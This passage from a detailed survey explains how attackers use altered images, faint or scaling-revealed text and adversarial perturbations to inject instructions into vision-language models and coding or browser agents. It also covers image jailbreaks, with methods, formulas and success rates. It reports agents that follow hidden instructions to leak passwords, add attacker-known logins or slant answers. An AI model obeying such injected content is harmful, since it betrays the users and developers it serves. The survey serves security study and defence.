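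The model's reply can also expose the attack. In dialog poisoning, the user can read the instruction in the model's first answer. Bagdasaryan and colleagues admit that the attack is therefore not stealthy and suggest paraphrasing as a partial remedy. A targeted-output attack doesn't have quite the same problem, because the message is the lure and the attacker wants the user to read it. But the message is fixed in advance, so it will look odd if it doesn't answer the user's question.

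### Answers that stay on topic

Two of the four researchers, Bagdasaryan (now spelled Bagdasarian) and Shmatikov, later worked with Zhang and colleagues on an attack without either giveaway. Their altered picture makes the model answer whatever the user asks about it with a slant the attacker chose, rather than produce a sentence the attacker dictated. They call such pictures self-interpreting images.

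They define success with two yes-or-no tests. Let $p$ be the user's question, $x$ the picture, $y$ the answer and $z$ the property that the attacker wants, such as a positive tone or a link. Then $\alpha(y, z) = 1$ if the answer has the property, and $\beta(p, x, y) = 1$ if it is an appropriate response to the question about the picture. The attacker wants both to equal 1. This doesn't fit the definition by Liu and colleagues, in which an attack succeeds if the model accomplishes the injected task instead of the user's, because here the model still does the user's task and the harm is in how it answers. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) returns to the older aim, using an altered picture to make the model treat the user's unchanged question as a different task.

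To build a picture, Zhang and colleagues had ChatGPT write 100 questions about it and answer each one with the desired slant. They used 40 of these pairs to compute the perturbation and kept 60 for testing. The formula is much like the one from 2023, except that the target answer now changes with the question and the perturbation has a size limit. A single perturbation has to suit 40 different answers that share a slant, so it can't simply store one of them. Each picture took one to three and a half hours on one or two graphics cards.

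They explain the effect through soft prompts. Developers can steer a language model by adding optimised vectors to its input where words would normally go. An outsider can't enter vectors in a chat window but can upload a picture, which the system converts into vectors for the language model. Those vectors needn't correspond to anything a person could type. The modality gap stopped Bagdasaryan and colleagues from making a file that imitates a typed sentence, but it doesn't stop an attacker who has no need to imitate one.

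Zhang and colleagues tested twelve slants on 15 pictures and three models, each with a 13-billion-parameter language model. Each cell below gives the percentages of answers with the desired property for the clean picture, the clean picture with the instruction typed openly, and the poisoned picture, in that order.

| Slant | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 18 / 61 / 44 | 13 / 68 / 41 | 11 / 36 / 43 |
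| Negative tone | 16 / 16 / 33 | 3 / 25 / 5 | 26 / 2 / 18 |
| In Spanish | 0 / 79 / 80 | 0 / 1 / 21 | 0 / 1 / 37 |
| Republican bias | 0 / 22 / 45 | 0 / 27 / 18 | 0 / 13 / 27 |
| Promotes an investment | 0 / 36 / 51 | 0 / 9 / 33 | 0 / 1 / 49 |
| Contains the attacker's link | 0 / 11 / 22 | 0 / 9 / 25 | 0 / 1 / 31 |

The link row matters most for phishing. Between a fifth and a third of the answers about poisoned pictures included the attacker's link, and no answer about a clean picture did. That rate could be enough for an attacker who sends a picture to thousands of people. The attack meant to produce a negative tone barely worked on LLaVA, and on InstructBLIP negative answers were less common with the poisoned picture than with the clean one.

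Zhang and colleagues say that all twelve slants did about as well as typed instructions, which somewhat overstates the results. Three of the twelve ask for English, formal or neutral answers, which the models mostly gave anyway. For informal answers, the poisoned picture reached 18% on MiniGPT-4, compared with 60% for a typed instruction. Where the pictures did much better than typed instructions, the models were often very bad at following the typed ones. For example, LLaVA answered in Spanish 1% of the time when a typed instruction asked it to. Zhang and colleagues conjecture, but don't test, that training LLaVA to describe images suppressed abilities that its underlying language model still has, and that the altered picture brings them back.

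ChatGPT, acting as judge, found about 96% of the answers relevant to the question and the picture. It found none relevant when the pictures were built to jailbreak the model. Poisoning still changed the pictures' encodings substantially, even if the answers didn't show it. A poisoned picture's encoding should be about as similar to the original's as that of a flipped or slightly blurred copy. On MiniGPT-4, the similarity was 0.58, compared with 0.69 for such copies and 0.54 for an unrelated picture.

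People might see a change too. The usual limit was 32 brightness levels out of 255, four times the example in the first section, so a pixel at 120 could end up anywhere from 88 to 152. Halving the limit cut positive answers on MiniGPT-4 from 44% to 26%, not far above the 18% for clean pictures. Saving the picture as a JPEG had a similar effect, cutting positive answers to 23%. A version that confines the changes to a patch still got 52% positive answers after compression, but the patch is plainly visible.

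The attack also worked on some models it wasn't built for. Pictures made with MiniGPT-4 raised the share of positive answers from 13% to 47% on LLaVA and from 11% to 31% on InstructBLIP. These figures may overstate the attack's success, because Zhang and colleagues saved ten versions of each perturbation and reported the most successful, and a real attacker might not know which one that is. On GPT-4o, the only commercial model in the test, positive answers fell from 28% to 23% and negative answers rose from 5% to 6%. Their transfer averages, 39% positive and 33% negative, exclude GPT-4o.

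A victim is less likely to notice this attack because nothing in the conversation looks out of place. In one example, the user shows LLaVA a chart in which a share price drops sharply and asks how the drop could affect investors' confidence. With the clean chart, LLaVA answers that investors may grow cautious. With a chart altered to produce a positive tone, it answers that the drop could be a chance to buy at a lower price. Both answers address the question, and both are things people say about falling shares. To catch the slant, the user would have to ask the same question about the original chart, which they don't have.

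Other answers would seem strange to most people. When asked what the red of an apple represents, LLaVA answered the redistribution of wealth for one political slant and the blood of American patriots for the other. Zhang and colleagues did not show any of these answers to users, and they leave to future research whether people find them plausible or persuasive. The claim that the attack is stealthy therefore rests on the form of the answers and on ChatGPT's rating of them as relevant.

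## How does this differ from a jailbreak?

In a jailbreak, the user wants a forbidden answer and attacks the developer's rules to get it, for example by uploading an altered picture to make a chatbot write threats. A user-carried injection instead keeps a user who wants an honest answer from getting one. People often confuse the two because an attacker can compute the altered picture in much the same way for both. Willison (2024) complained that he kept seeing "prompt injection" used to mean jailbreaking.

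Researchers who distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections often do so by the attacker's goal, as do *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) and the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026). A jailbreaker wants prohibited content, while an injector wants to take over the task. This sorts typical cases correctly, but it ignores who is harmed, and someone other than the user may also want the chatbot to produce prohibited content.

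### The image jailbreaks of 2023

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested whether models trained to be harmless stay harmless when someone searches for the worst possible input. They first used text to attack Vicuna, a chat model trained to avoid toxic replies. The better of two existing search methods could change up to 30 tokens, and it made Vicuna produce a chosen toxic phrase in at most 8% of attempts.

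The search methods' low success rate on Vicuna could mean that the model was robust or that the search was poor. To find out, researchers tested the methods on an older model, GPT-2, using puzzles they had confirmed by brute force to be solvable. The better method solved 11% of them, and 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. The low rate on Vicuna is therefore weak evidence that Vicuna was safe.

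Attacks using pictures were far easier. Carlini's team started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the model was likely to begin its reply with the toxic phrase. This worked every time on LLaVA, LLaMA-Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4. The team calls LLaVA ten times more vulnerable than the others, but the average changes to the image they report (0.86 for LLaVA, 2.5 to 3.9 for the rest) give a factor of about 3 to 4.5.

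The attack reached the 100% rate under favorable conditions. A reply counted as toxic if it contained the chosen words anywhere, there was effectively no limit on how much the picture could change, and the pictures started as noise. The tests covered only small open models because GPT-4 and Gemini didn't yet accept pictures from the public.

Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, looked for a single picture that would work with any harmful request. They collected 66 insulting sentences, $y_1$ to $y_{66}$, and searched for the picture that made a model most likely to produce them:

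$$x_{adv} = \arg\min_{x \in \mathcal{B}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{66} -\ln p(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of pictures the attacker may use, such as those that differ from some original by no more than a fixed amount. The penalty is the one Bagdasaryan and colleagues used, but without the user's question, because the attacker will type the request later and doesn't have to guess what someone else will ask.

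They then gave MiniGPT-4 the picture together with 40 harmful requests, collected ten replies to each, and checked by hand whether the model had complied. The table gives the percentage of replies in which it did.

| Kind of request | Unaltered picture | Changes of up to 16 levels in 255 | No limit on changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a group's identity | 26.2 | 61.5 | 78.5 |
| Disinformation | 48.9 | 58.9 | 91.1 |
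| Violence and crime | 50.1 | 80.0 | 84.0 |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

The 66 sentences were insults, but the picture also made the model more willing to help with crimes. It seems to have weakened the model's refusals in general, as well as teaching it some phrases to repeat. However, MiniGPT-4 already complied with half the requests about violence when given the unaltered picture, so there wasn't much refusal to overcome.

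A version of LLaVA with stricter safety training is a better test. On 1,225 prompts known to provoke toxic text, it gave toxic replies 9.2% of the time with no attack and 52.3% of the time with an attack picture built using that same model. Pictures built using the other two models raised the rate to only 17.9% and 20.6%, even with the most successful of four pictures from each.

Qi and colleagues also ran the attack with text in place of the picture. The text attack took about twelve times as much computation and was less effective. On requests about violence, the model complied less often (24.0%) than with no attack.

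Audio jailbreaks belong to the same class because the user is still the attacker, playing or uploading a recording to get past the safety training. Qi and colleagues tested only pictures and conjectured that the attack would also work with sound.

### One method, two attackers

Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023), in *Jailbreak in Pieces*, tried one method under both threat models. It requires less access than the attacks above because the attacker needs the vision encoder but not the language model behind it. The models they tested used a published version of CLIP as the encoder.

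The attacker chooses a target picture that openly shows the forbidden thing and alters a harmless-looking picture until the encoder's output for the two is nearly the same:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x \in \mathcal{B}} \; \big\lVert \mathcal{I}(x_{target}) - \mathcal{I}(x) \big\rVert_2$$

The encoder is $\mathcal{I}$, and the bars measure the distance between its two outputs. Because the language model receives only the encoder's output, it treats the altered picture as if it were the target. Matching one picture to another avoids the modality gap that Bagdasaryan and colleagues encountered with typed sentences. Shayegani and colleagues also tried matching pictures to the output of CLIP's text encoder, but that jailbreak worked less than 1% of the time.

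In the jailbreak test, the attacker accompanies a picture with a vague question about its contents. The question itself contains nothing to refuse because the forbidden subject is in the picture. The test used 6,400 queries covering eight kinds of prohibited content. With pictures as targets, the average success rate was 85% to 87% on LLaVA and 60% to 63% on LLaMA-Adapter V2.

In the indirect injection tests, a hypothetical honest user asks for a cover letter, a message about buying groceries, or an email asking the boss for a day off, in a conversation that already contains a stranger's picture. An attempt succeeded if the model wrote what the user asked for and also included the attacker's content. Each of the three requests was tested with nine pictures, 25 times per picture on each of two models, for a total of 1,350 queries. Average success rates were 75% to 81% on LLaVA and 36% to 42%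 on LLaMA-Adapter V2.

Injection succeeded less often than jailbreaking on both models, and much less often on LLaMA-Adapter V2. One likely reason is that the attacker's content has to share the reply with the user's task. When the attack failed on LLaMA-Adapter V2, the model sometimes only wrote the letter and sometimes only described the picture. Shayegani and colleagues attribute this to the model's poor understanding of pictures and poor instruction-following, so a more capable model would be easier to inject. The two tests used different requests, though, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the competing task reduces the attack's success.

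Two other reasons for caution about the injection figures are that the researchers judged the replies themselves and that they give no rate for unaltered pictures. It's also unclear why someone asking for a day off would have a stranger's picture in the chat. The researchers suggest it could come from an email attachment, a sticker or a website, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues' assumption that the user asks about the picture is more plausible.

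The pictures in these tests mostly conveyed things such as people or objects, and commands were much harder to convey. In a further test, the target pictures contained written instructions, and the user asked the model to read the text. At the usual level of randomness, LLaVA read and obeyed an instruction at most 21% of the time, and LLaMA-Adapter V2 at most 3%. With randomness turned nearly off, LLaVA obeyed one instruction 79% of the time and another 3%.

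Shayegani and colleagues attribute this partly to CLIP's training on pictures of real objects, and partly to models having learned to describe pictures rather than follow instructions in them. An attacker with access only to the encoder can apparently introduce a subject into someone's letter fairly often, but can't reliably control what the model does.

Classifying attacks by aim can miss half of what a paper like this covers. *Unbridled Icarus* (Fan, Cao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of image attacks, lists the method only under jailbreaks. It also calls the method black-box, although the method fits the survey's own definition of grey-box access, which includes having the encoder's gradients.

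### The two threat models compared

| Point | Jailbreak with a picture or recording | User-carried injection |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text prompt? | The attacker, who can fit it to the file | The victim, so the attacker has to guess |
| Does a genuine task compete? | No | Yes, the user's own question |
| Must the file look or sound normal? | No, unless a filter checks it | Normal enough for the victim to upload it |
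| What counts as success? | Content the model should have refused | A reply that serves the attacker, whatever it contains |
| Which safeguard is beaten? | Safety training | The rule that files are material to work on, with no authority to give orders |

We can infer little about user-carried injection from the 2023 jailbreak results because the two attacks place different demands on how an image looks. Carlini and colleagues point out that a malicious user has no need for stealth, while a third party may face stricter constraints. A user attacking a chatbot can upload visible noise, but a third party has to produce something another person will want to ask about. A jailbreaker may still care about appearance if the developer screens uploads, which is partly why Shayegani and colleagues wanted harmless-looking pictures.

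The attacks also need different scoring. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which covers text, sends a system a hazardous request plainly and then in disguise, and measures whether the disguise makes a violating response more likely. This works because the tester knows the harmful request and it stays the same. In an injection test, the user's request is innocent, so the tester has to specify the attacker's aim separately and check each reply for it. If the attack is meant to go unnoticed, the tester must also check whether the reply still answers the user, as Zhang and colleagues did with their slanted answers.

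*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) summarises how several vendors rank the things a model reads. Safety rules come first, followed by the provider's and developer's instructions, then the user's message, and finally uploaded files, which have no authority. A jailbreak targets the safety rules, while an injection through a file lets something with no authority override the user or the developer. The ranking isn't a standard, and vendors differ on parts of it, but it shows why passing a test of the safeguard against one attack is no evidence about the safeguard against the other.

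A safeguard may also block an instruction from one source but miss it from another. Shayegani and colleagues found that Microsoft's Bing often ended the conversation when they typed an injected instruction, but followed the instruction when it was written in an image. Greshake and colleagues had found the same gap in Bing Chat with instructions placed in web pages.

Injection is easier to defend against than jailbreaking in one respect. The victim of an injection is usually using a service whose developer wants to protect them and can add checks to it. A jailbreaker can download an open model and run it without any outside checks, and Qi and colleagues note that filters around an online service do not prevent this.

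### Replies that break no content rule

Safety training teaches a model to refuse to produce certain kinds of content. The phishing reply about the bird recording contains no such content, and a museum's chatbot might legitimately offer a similar link. The harm comes from where the link leads and who chose it, and neither is evident from the wording. Nobody made a dangerous request, so even a model that refused all such requests would give this reply.

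Damianakis and Psounis give the example of an attacker making a customer-support bot recommend a competitor. Recommending a company is ordinary behaviour for a chatbot, and here it breaks only that application's rules. The bot is what computer scientists call a confused deputy, a program that uses its proper authority for the wrong person. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* applies the term to prompt injection. To spot the problem, the model or the software around it must track where an instruction came from, and judging the content of a reply doesn't reveal that.

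A refusal can be what the attacker wants. Chen and colleagues altered some recordings to make the model refuse. A user who asks about a harmless voice message and gets a refusal has been denied the service, but a benchmark that counts refusals as safe would record no harm.

Refusal training still limits what an injector can get. Bagdasaryan and colleagues designed one of their pictures to make LLaVA explain how to burn down the house, and a model that reliably refused to discuss arson would have stopped the attack. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) treats injection and jailbreaking as successive steps. The injection puts the attacker's instructions into the conversation, and a jailbreak within those instructions gets the model to do what it would otherwise refuse. An attacker who wants only a false summary or a link can skip the jailbreak.

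### Four hard cases

A common simplification is that the attacker is the user in a jailbreak and someone else in a prompt injection. A more careful comparison separates three roles: the attacker, whose aim the reply serves; the carrier, who gives the model the file or message; and the victim, who is harmed.

| Case | Attacker | Carrier | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's image makes the chatbot abuse its user | The stranger | The user, unaware | The user |
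| A user knowingly uploads a jailbreak image made by someone else | The user, with the maker's help | The user, knowingly | Whoever the content harms, and the developer whose rules it breaks |
| An untrusted member of a group chat addresses another person's bot | The member | The member | The bot's owner |
| A job applicant poisons the photograph in a CV | The applicant | The recruiter, unaware | The employer and the other applicants |

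If a poisoned image or recording makes a chatbot abuse its user, a definition based on the attacker's objective counts this as a jailbreak, because the model's training should prevent abuse. But the user receives the abuse without asking for it, so this is also a user-carried injection whose output happens to be forbidden. Carlini and colleagues say their attacks would probably also work when an honest user copies an attacker's data. Their image experiment is closer to this case than its usual label suggests, because its text prompts came from ordinary conversations rather than harmful requests. The picture is unrealistic, though, since few people would upload noise and ask about it. Of the hard cases, this is the one where better safety training would help most directly.

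Qi and colleagues warn that a picture that works with many requests could spread online and be used by people with no special knowledge. This is still a jailbreak even when someone else made the picture, because the user wants the forbidden answer and knows what the picture is for. The maker needed a model's weights but the user needs only the file, so developers can't assume that attackers who upload such pictures are experts.

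The victim of a jailbreak is harder to identify than the victim of an injection. *Beware EviLLM* (2026), which studies attacks on people who use models to write code, notes that it is often unclear who the victim is. If a user asks for threats against a neighbour, the neighbour is the victim, but a rude poem may harm only the developer's reputation. If the person who made a jailbreak image also hid a second aim in it, such as showing the user a link to a phishing site, the user who uploads it is both trying to get around the developer's rules and delivering an injection against themselves.

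When a group chat member types an attack straight to the bot, it is direct injection by the usual definition. But the bot works for its owner, who may not be watching, and any files or accounts it can reach belong to the owner. Whom the bot works for therefore matters more than who typed the message. The ranking by Damianakis and Psounis gives a user's message some authority and outside material none. If the software passes every message in the group to the model as a user's message, a stranger gets the same authority as the owner.

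The member may also post a poisoned picture and wait for the owner to ask the bot about it. This is an ordinary user-carried injection, with the owner as the carrier. If the member only wants forbidden content for their own use, the attack is a jailbreak of somebody else's bot.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues list a job candidate's photo as one way to deliver a poisoned image. A recruiter uploads the CV containing the photo and asks the chatbot whether the candidate is suitable. Liu and colleagues describe a CV with extra text added, but here the file may contain no added words to find. A reply that calls the candidate well qualified breaks no content rule.

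The other applicants never use the chatbot, but they may lose the job because of a conversation they didn't take part in and can't inspect. A threat model limited to the chatbot's user leaves them out. If the applicant uploads the CV to the company's website and software, rather than a recruiter, passes it to a model, the injection is still indirect. The applicant is then a user of the website, but the employer is still the one using the model.

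## How does a poisoned image reach the chatbot, and what can the user notice?

Victims who do less to get a poisoned image to the chatbot have fewer chances to notice something wrong. A recruiter who uploads an applicant's CV has to open the file, choose to use a chatbot and type a question. Other victims only ask about a web page that happens to contain a poisoned picture, and some never learn that a picture was involved.

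The table lists four routes, starting with the one that requires the most from the victim. Its last column refers to the three assumptions behind most text attacks: the system fetches the hostile content, the instruction is in readable language, and the attacker doesn't need the model's weights.

| Route | What the victim does | What the victim has to trust | Text-era assumptions that still hold |
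|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | Gives the chatbot a picture that someone sent or posted | The sender | Readable language and no weights, if the attacker writes words in the picture |
| Screenshot | Captures part of a web page and asks about it | The site | The same two |
| Fetched picture | Asks about a page, mailbox or code repository | The site, and everyone who can add to it | All three, if the attacker writes words in the picture |
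| Agent to agent | Gives an agent a job | The assistant's answer | Only that the content arrives without the victim's help |

### Uploading a picture someone sent

By mid-July 2023, Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, accepted pictures. In *Image to Prompt Injection with Google Bard*, Rehberger (2023) added written instructions to a picture and asked Bard to describe it. Bard followed the instructions and performed a Rickroll, a prank that gives people a Rick Astley song when they expect something else. Rehberger wrote on Twitter that this worked better than he had expected.

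Rehberger's test of Bard was small. He was both the attacker and the user, he reported one example, and he did not settle how well the words could be hidden. He also wondered whether Bard would pick up text from other parts of a file, such as metadata like the date and camera model. But he needed no access to Bard's weights. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried written instructions on two open research models that year and failed, so the commercial product was easier to attack in this way.

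This route requires the user to trust the sender, but that protects the user less than it might seem, because a friend who forwards a funny picture also forwards whatever a stranger wrote in it. Checking that the message came from the friend doesn't show whether the picture is poisoned.

If a chatbot has no tools, the attacker needs the user to believe the reply or act on it. A chatbot with tools can act on the attacker's instructions itself. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes such an attack on the Gemini CLI, a program for using Google's models by typing commands. The firm uploaded a harmless-looking picture containing instructions that became visible only when the software shrank it. The model followed them and used Zapier, a service that connects apps, to send data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker's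 email address. The firm had set up Zapier with a default configuration that approves every tool call without asking, so the user didn't have to do anything after uploading the picture.

### Taking a screenshot of a page

On this route, the victim makes the poisoned image by taking a screenshot of a web page. Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, has an assistant that lets people take a screenshot of a page and ask about it. In October 2025, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib, showed that the assistant would follow instructions the user had probably not seen, because they were written in faint light blue on a yellow background. The assistant read the words in the screenshot, treated them like part of the user's request, and could then use the browser's tools on the attacker's behalf.

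The consequences can be serious because a browser assistant works with the accounts the user is already logged in to, such as email or banking. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data. Chaikin and Sahib point out that this protection doesn't help when the assistant moves between sites acting as the user.

Both have a commercial interest in the subject because they work for Brave, which makes a rival browser and plans to offer its users agentic browsing, in which an assistant acts on websites for them. They found the problem on 1 October 2025, reported it to Perplexity the same day and published the details on 21 October. They give a demonstration but no success rate.

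They also couldn't tell how Comet read the words, because its code isn't public. It may have used optical character recognition (OCR), in which separate software turns the letters in a picture into text before the language model receives them. A developer could then check the extracted text, as with a transcript of speech. If the model processes the pixels directly, there is no extracted text to check.

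Written words probably work better than adversarial perturbations when the image reaches the chatbot as a screenshot. The attacker doesn't control the victim's window size, the zoom level or which part of the page the victim captures. Faint letters can survive changes in all of these, whereas a perturbation depends on the values of individual pixels.

A user who shares a screenshot trusts the site and also trusts that they saw everything in the image. The second kind of trust is easy to overlook because people reasonably think of a screenshot as a record of what they were looking at. It also records anything they missed on that part of the screen.

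### Asking about something the system fetches

An attack can require even less action from the victim. Chaikin and Sahib found that Fellou, another AI browser, sent a page's contents to its language model as soon as the user asked it to go there, even if the user hadn't requested a summary. Fellou resisted hidden instructions to some degree but treated visible ones as trusted input. That attack used ordinary page text, but a system that fetches pictures automatically is open to the same attack through instructions inside them. A mailbox is similarly exposed, since anyone who knows the address can send a picture to it.

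The best-documented cases involving images come from programming. Software projects keep their files in repositories, many of them public. A stranger can propose a change through a pull request, which maintainers may accept ("merge") or reject. Programmers increasingly use agents that read the repository and write code for it.

On 11 July 2026, Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the academic ASSET Research Group disclosed an attack on such agents that they call Ghostcommit. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* (2026), a security company's summary, describes two stages. In the first, the attacker submits a pull request that adds a PNG image containing harmful instructions, along with a file of coding conventions for agents, which refers to the image. A human reviewer sees only that the request adds an image file and usually doesn't open it, and automated reviewers such as Cursor Bugbot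 and CodeRabbit skip images by default. The second stage begins some time after the merge, when a developer asks an agent for a routine piece of code. The agent reads the conventions, opens the image and follows the instructions, copying the project's passwords and access keys into the new code in an encoded form that software scanning for leaked secrets doesn't recognise. If the developer publishes the code, the attacker can decode the passwords and keys.

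The developer who is harmed may never have seen the pull request. Trusting the repository means trusting everyone whose changes the maintainers have merged. A warning to be careful with files from strangers is of little use to this developer, because nobody sent them a file.

The researchers also looked at 6,480 pull requests from 300 of the most active public repositories over 90 days. According to NSFOCUS, 73% of the merged ones had received no substantive review from a person or a bot. NSFOCUS cites this as one reason pictures are dangerous, but a plain-text instruction would have got through those requests too. The picture gives the attacker an advantage mainly in the other 27%, where a person or bot did check the text. The 73% may also include changes by the projects' own maintainers, who probably face less scrutiny than strangers.

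An agent's response depended heavily on the program around the model. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026), a summary by another security company, compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in three coding tools. The model leaked the secrets in Cursor and Antigravity. In Claude Code, Anthropic's own tool, it read the same conventions but refused, saying that sending out secrets was inappropriate. Claude Code refused with every model the researchers tested.

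That is a real difference, but Sonnet refused because of the task in the instructions, and an attacker can choose a task that looks more like normal programming.

DeepKeep, a company that sells security for AI systems, claims to have done this with an attack it calls InkJect, according to the South African technology news site IT-Online. The attacker puts a picture with hard-to-see instructions in a public repository, and the user asks a model to build a feature using that repository as a reference. In one test, a developer asked for a basic information page on a website, and the model also added a login system with administrator credentials that the attacker knew. Adding a login system is an ordinary job for a coding agent, so a model has less reason to refuse it than a request to copy passwords.

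DeepKeep lists GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 as susceptible and says success rates varied among them, but it doesn't give the rates. Without them, it is hard to assess DeepKeep's most interesting claim, that models followed instructions in a picture that they would have flagged and refused in text. A drop in refusals from 99% to 95% would fit that description, and so would a complete failure to refuse. DeepKeep also calls InkJect a new class of vulnerability, but in 2023 Greshake and colleagues had already described planting text in code repositories and hiding prompts in images, although they didn't demonstrate the two together.

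This route differs the least of the four from the text attacks of 2023. The system still fetches the content, the instruction is in words, and the attacker doesn't need access to the model's weights. Putting the words in a picture mainly hides them from people and programs that check only text.

### One agent passing a picture to another

In the last route, the victim may have no contact with the picture or with the agent that first received it. The known example is Agent Smith, a 2024 study by Gu and colleagues that used agents built on LLaVA. According to Fan and colleagues, Gu's team used white-box access to compute an adversarial picture and gave it to one agent in a group whose members talk to one another. The chance that other agents became infected rose exponentially with each round of conversation.

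A simple model of contagion, which is much cruder than an experiment with real agents, shows where exponential growth comes from. Suppose that the agents meet in random pairs in every round. Let $c_t$ be the share of agents carrying the picture after round $t$, and let $p$ be the chance that a carrier infects an agent that doesn't have it. Then

$$c_{t+1} = c_t + p\,c_t\,(1 - c_t).$$

The last part is the share of agents newly infected in that round. To be infected, an agent must not already have the picture (a share of $1 - c_t$), must meet a carrier (a chance of $c_t$) and must catch the picture from it (a chance of $p$). While carriers are rare, their number is multiplied by about $1 + p$ each round. With $p = 0.5$ and one carrier among 1,000 agents at the start, there are about 56 carriers after ten rounds and about 880 after twenty.

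If each carrier in the same model also has a chance $r$ of discarding the picture in a round, the early growth factor becomes about $1 + p - r$, and the picture dies out when agents discard it faster than they pass it on. In practice, $p$ depends on the agent keeping and sending the picture, and on the software in between not damaging it. Zhang and colleagues found that saving their poisoned pictures as JPEGs removed most of the effect, so a system that compresses every picture it passes on could lower $p$ considerably.

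Text attacks can also spread, as Greshake and colleagues showed with an email assistant that forwarded an injection to every contact. Agent Smith also relies on automatic delivery, but unlike the email attack, it uses a picture with no readable instruction and requires access to the model's weights.

Fan and colleagues classify Agent Smith as a jailbreak because the infected agents produce harmful output. But the owner of an infected agent hasn't asked for that output, so this is another case where the usual label doesn't show who the victim is. The owner sees at most the agent's final answer and has to trust it without knowing which pictures influenced it.

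### Faint letters

Attackers have three main ways to hide an instruction in a picture. The simplest is low-contrast text, such as Brave's example of light blue text on a yellow background. A difference of a few brightness levels may be too faint for a person to notice, but it still changes the numbers the model receives.

IT-Online mentions the trick of hiding white text on a white background in connection with InkJect. Software can extract such text from a web page or PDF whatever its colour, but a picture contains only pixels, so a model can't read letters that exactly match the background. The letters have to differ slightly from the background, and a person could therefore in principle find them.

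In *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, Zhu (2025) measured how faint the letters can be. Zhu first tested models on a picture of a tiger with openly visible text. All of them could repeat the words, but only the largest (a 72-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, Qwen-VL-Max and the GPT-4 family) followed a simple instruction in the picture. Only the GPT-4 models followed a harder instruction to describe a different animal.

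Zhu then tested the large LLaVA model on 500 photos of cats and dogs. The model had to pick each animal's breed from four options, and it was right 91.0% of the time without an attack. The attack shifted pixels by a fixed amount in areas of even colour to form letters that spelled out an instruction to give a particular wrong answer. For comparison, Zhu computed perturbations on a smaller version of LLaVA and tested whether they also worked on the large one. The table gives the best result for each method, in percent.

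| Largest change per pixel value, in levels out of 255 | Any wrong answer: faint words | Any wrong answer: transferred perturbation | Attacker's answer: faint words | Attacker's answer: transferred perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 41.2 | 23.6 | 37.6 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 66.6 | 32.6 | 65.4 | 11.8 |
| 32 | 77.0 | 46.2 | 76.6 | 12.6 |

The model got 9% of the clean photos wrong, and the attacker's answer was picked at random from three wrong ones, so about 3% of answers would match it by chance. The perturbations did only a little better, even though the figures in the table come from a test that let the attacker change the picture after the software had resized it, which someone who can only send a file cannot do. In the stricter version of the test, the perturbations produced the attacker's answer 4.0% to 5.4% of the time.

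Faint words therefore worked much better than a perturbation computed on another model. The test didn't include a perturbation computed on the target itself, which Zhu judged would take too much computation for a model of that size. The attacker's task was also easy, because the attacker knew the question and wanted one of four answers the model was already choosing between. Getting a model to send an email would be harder.

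### Words that appear when the picture shrinks

Trail of Bits used a method in which the words aren't legible in the picture the user sees, so the letters don't need to be faint. When software shrinks a picture for the model, it replaces several pixels with one. The simplest way, nearest-neighbour scaling, keeps one pixel from each block and discards the rest.

The left grid below is a picture of 6 by 6 grey pixels, where 200 is light and 40 is dark. If the software keeps only the top-left pixel of each 3-by-3 block, shown in bold, the model receives the grid on the right.

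$$
\begin{array}{cccccc}
\mathbf{200} & 200 & 200 & \mathbf{40} & 200 & 200 \\
200 & 200 & 200 & 200 & 200 & 200 \\
200 & 200 & 200 & 200 & 200 & 200 \\
\mathbf{40} & 200 & 200 & \mathbf{200} & 200 & 200 \\
200 & 200 & 200 & 200 & 200 & 200 \\
200 & 200 & 200 & 200 & 200 & 200
\end{array}
\quad\longrightarrow\quad
\begin{array}{cc}
200 & 40 \\
40 & 200
\end{array}
$$

The user sees a light square in which 2 of the 36 pixels are dark, but the model receives a shrunken copy that is half dark. In a larger image, each block of pixels can supply one dot of a letter, and the letters become readable only when the software shrinks the image. If the software shrinks a photo sixfold in each direction, only one pixel in 36 reaches the model, so the attacker can leave about 97% of the photo unchanged.

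The result depends on the scaling method. If the software averaged each block instead, the two blocks with a speck would come out at 182 and the others at 200, and the pattern would nearly disappear. Bicubic scaling, a common method, is somewhere in between. It computes each new pixel $y$ from a neighbourhood of 16 old ones,

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{16} w_i x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is an old pixel's value and $w_i$ is its weight. The weights are unequal, so changing a pixel with a large weight has much more effect on the model's picture than changing one with a small weight. Trail of Bits hid its text in the dark parts of a picture by adjusting such pixels. After scaling, the background there turned red and the letters stayed black.

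The method worked on the Gemini CLI, Gemini's website and programming interface, Google's Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI assistant from another company. Trail of Bits gives no success rates. The attack had to be adapted to each system, because programs can implement the same scaling algorithm differently.

A model that accepts pictures at their original size may still be vulnerable to this, because the product around it may shrink them first. Interfaces make it harder to notice the difference between the uploaded picture and the one the model receives. The Gemini CLI shows no preview, and Vertex AI Studio shows the picture at its original high resolution, so even a careful user would be inspecting a version the model never receives.

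### Perturbations with nothing to read

An optimised perturbation hides the instruction more completely because the instruction doesn't appear in the picture as words at any size. A person who found the changed pixels would see only noise or texture.

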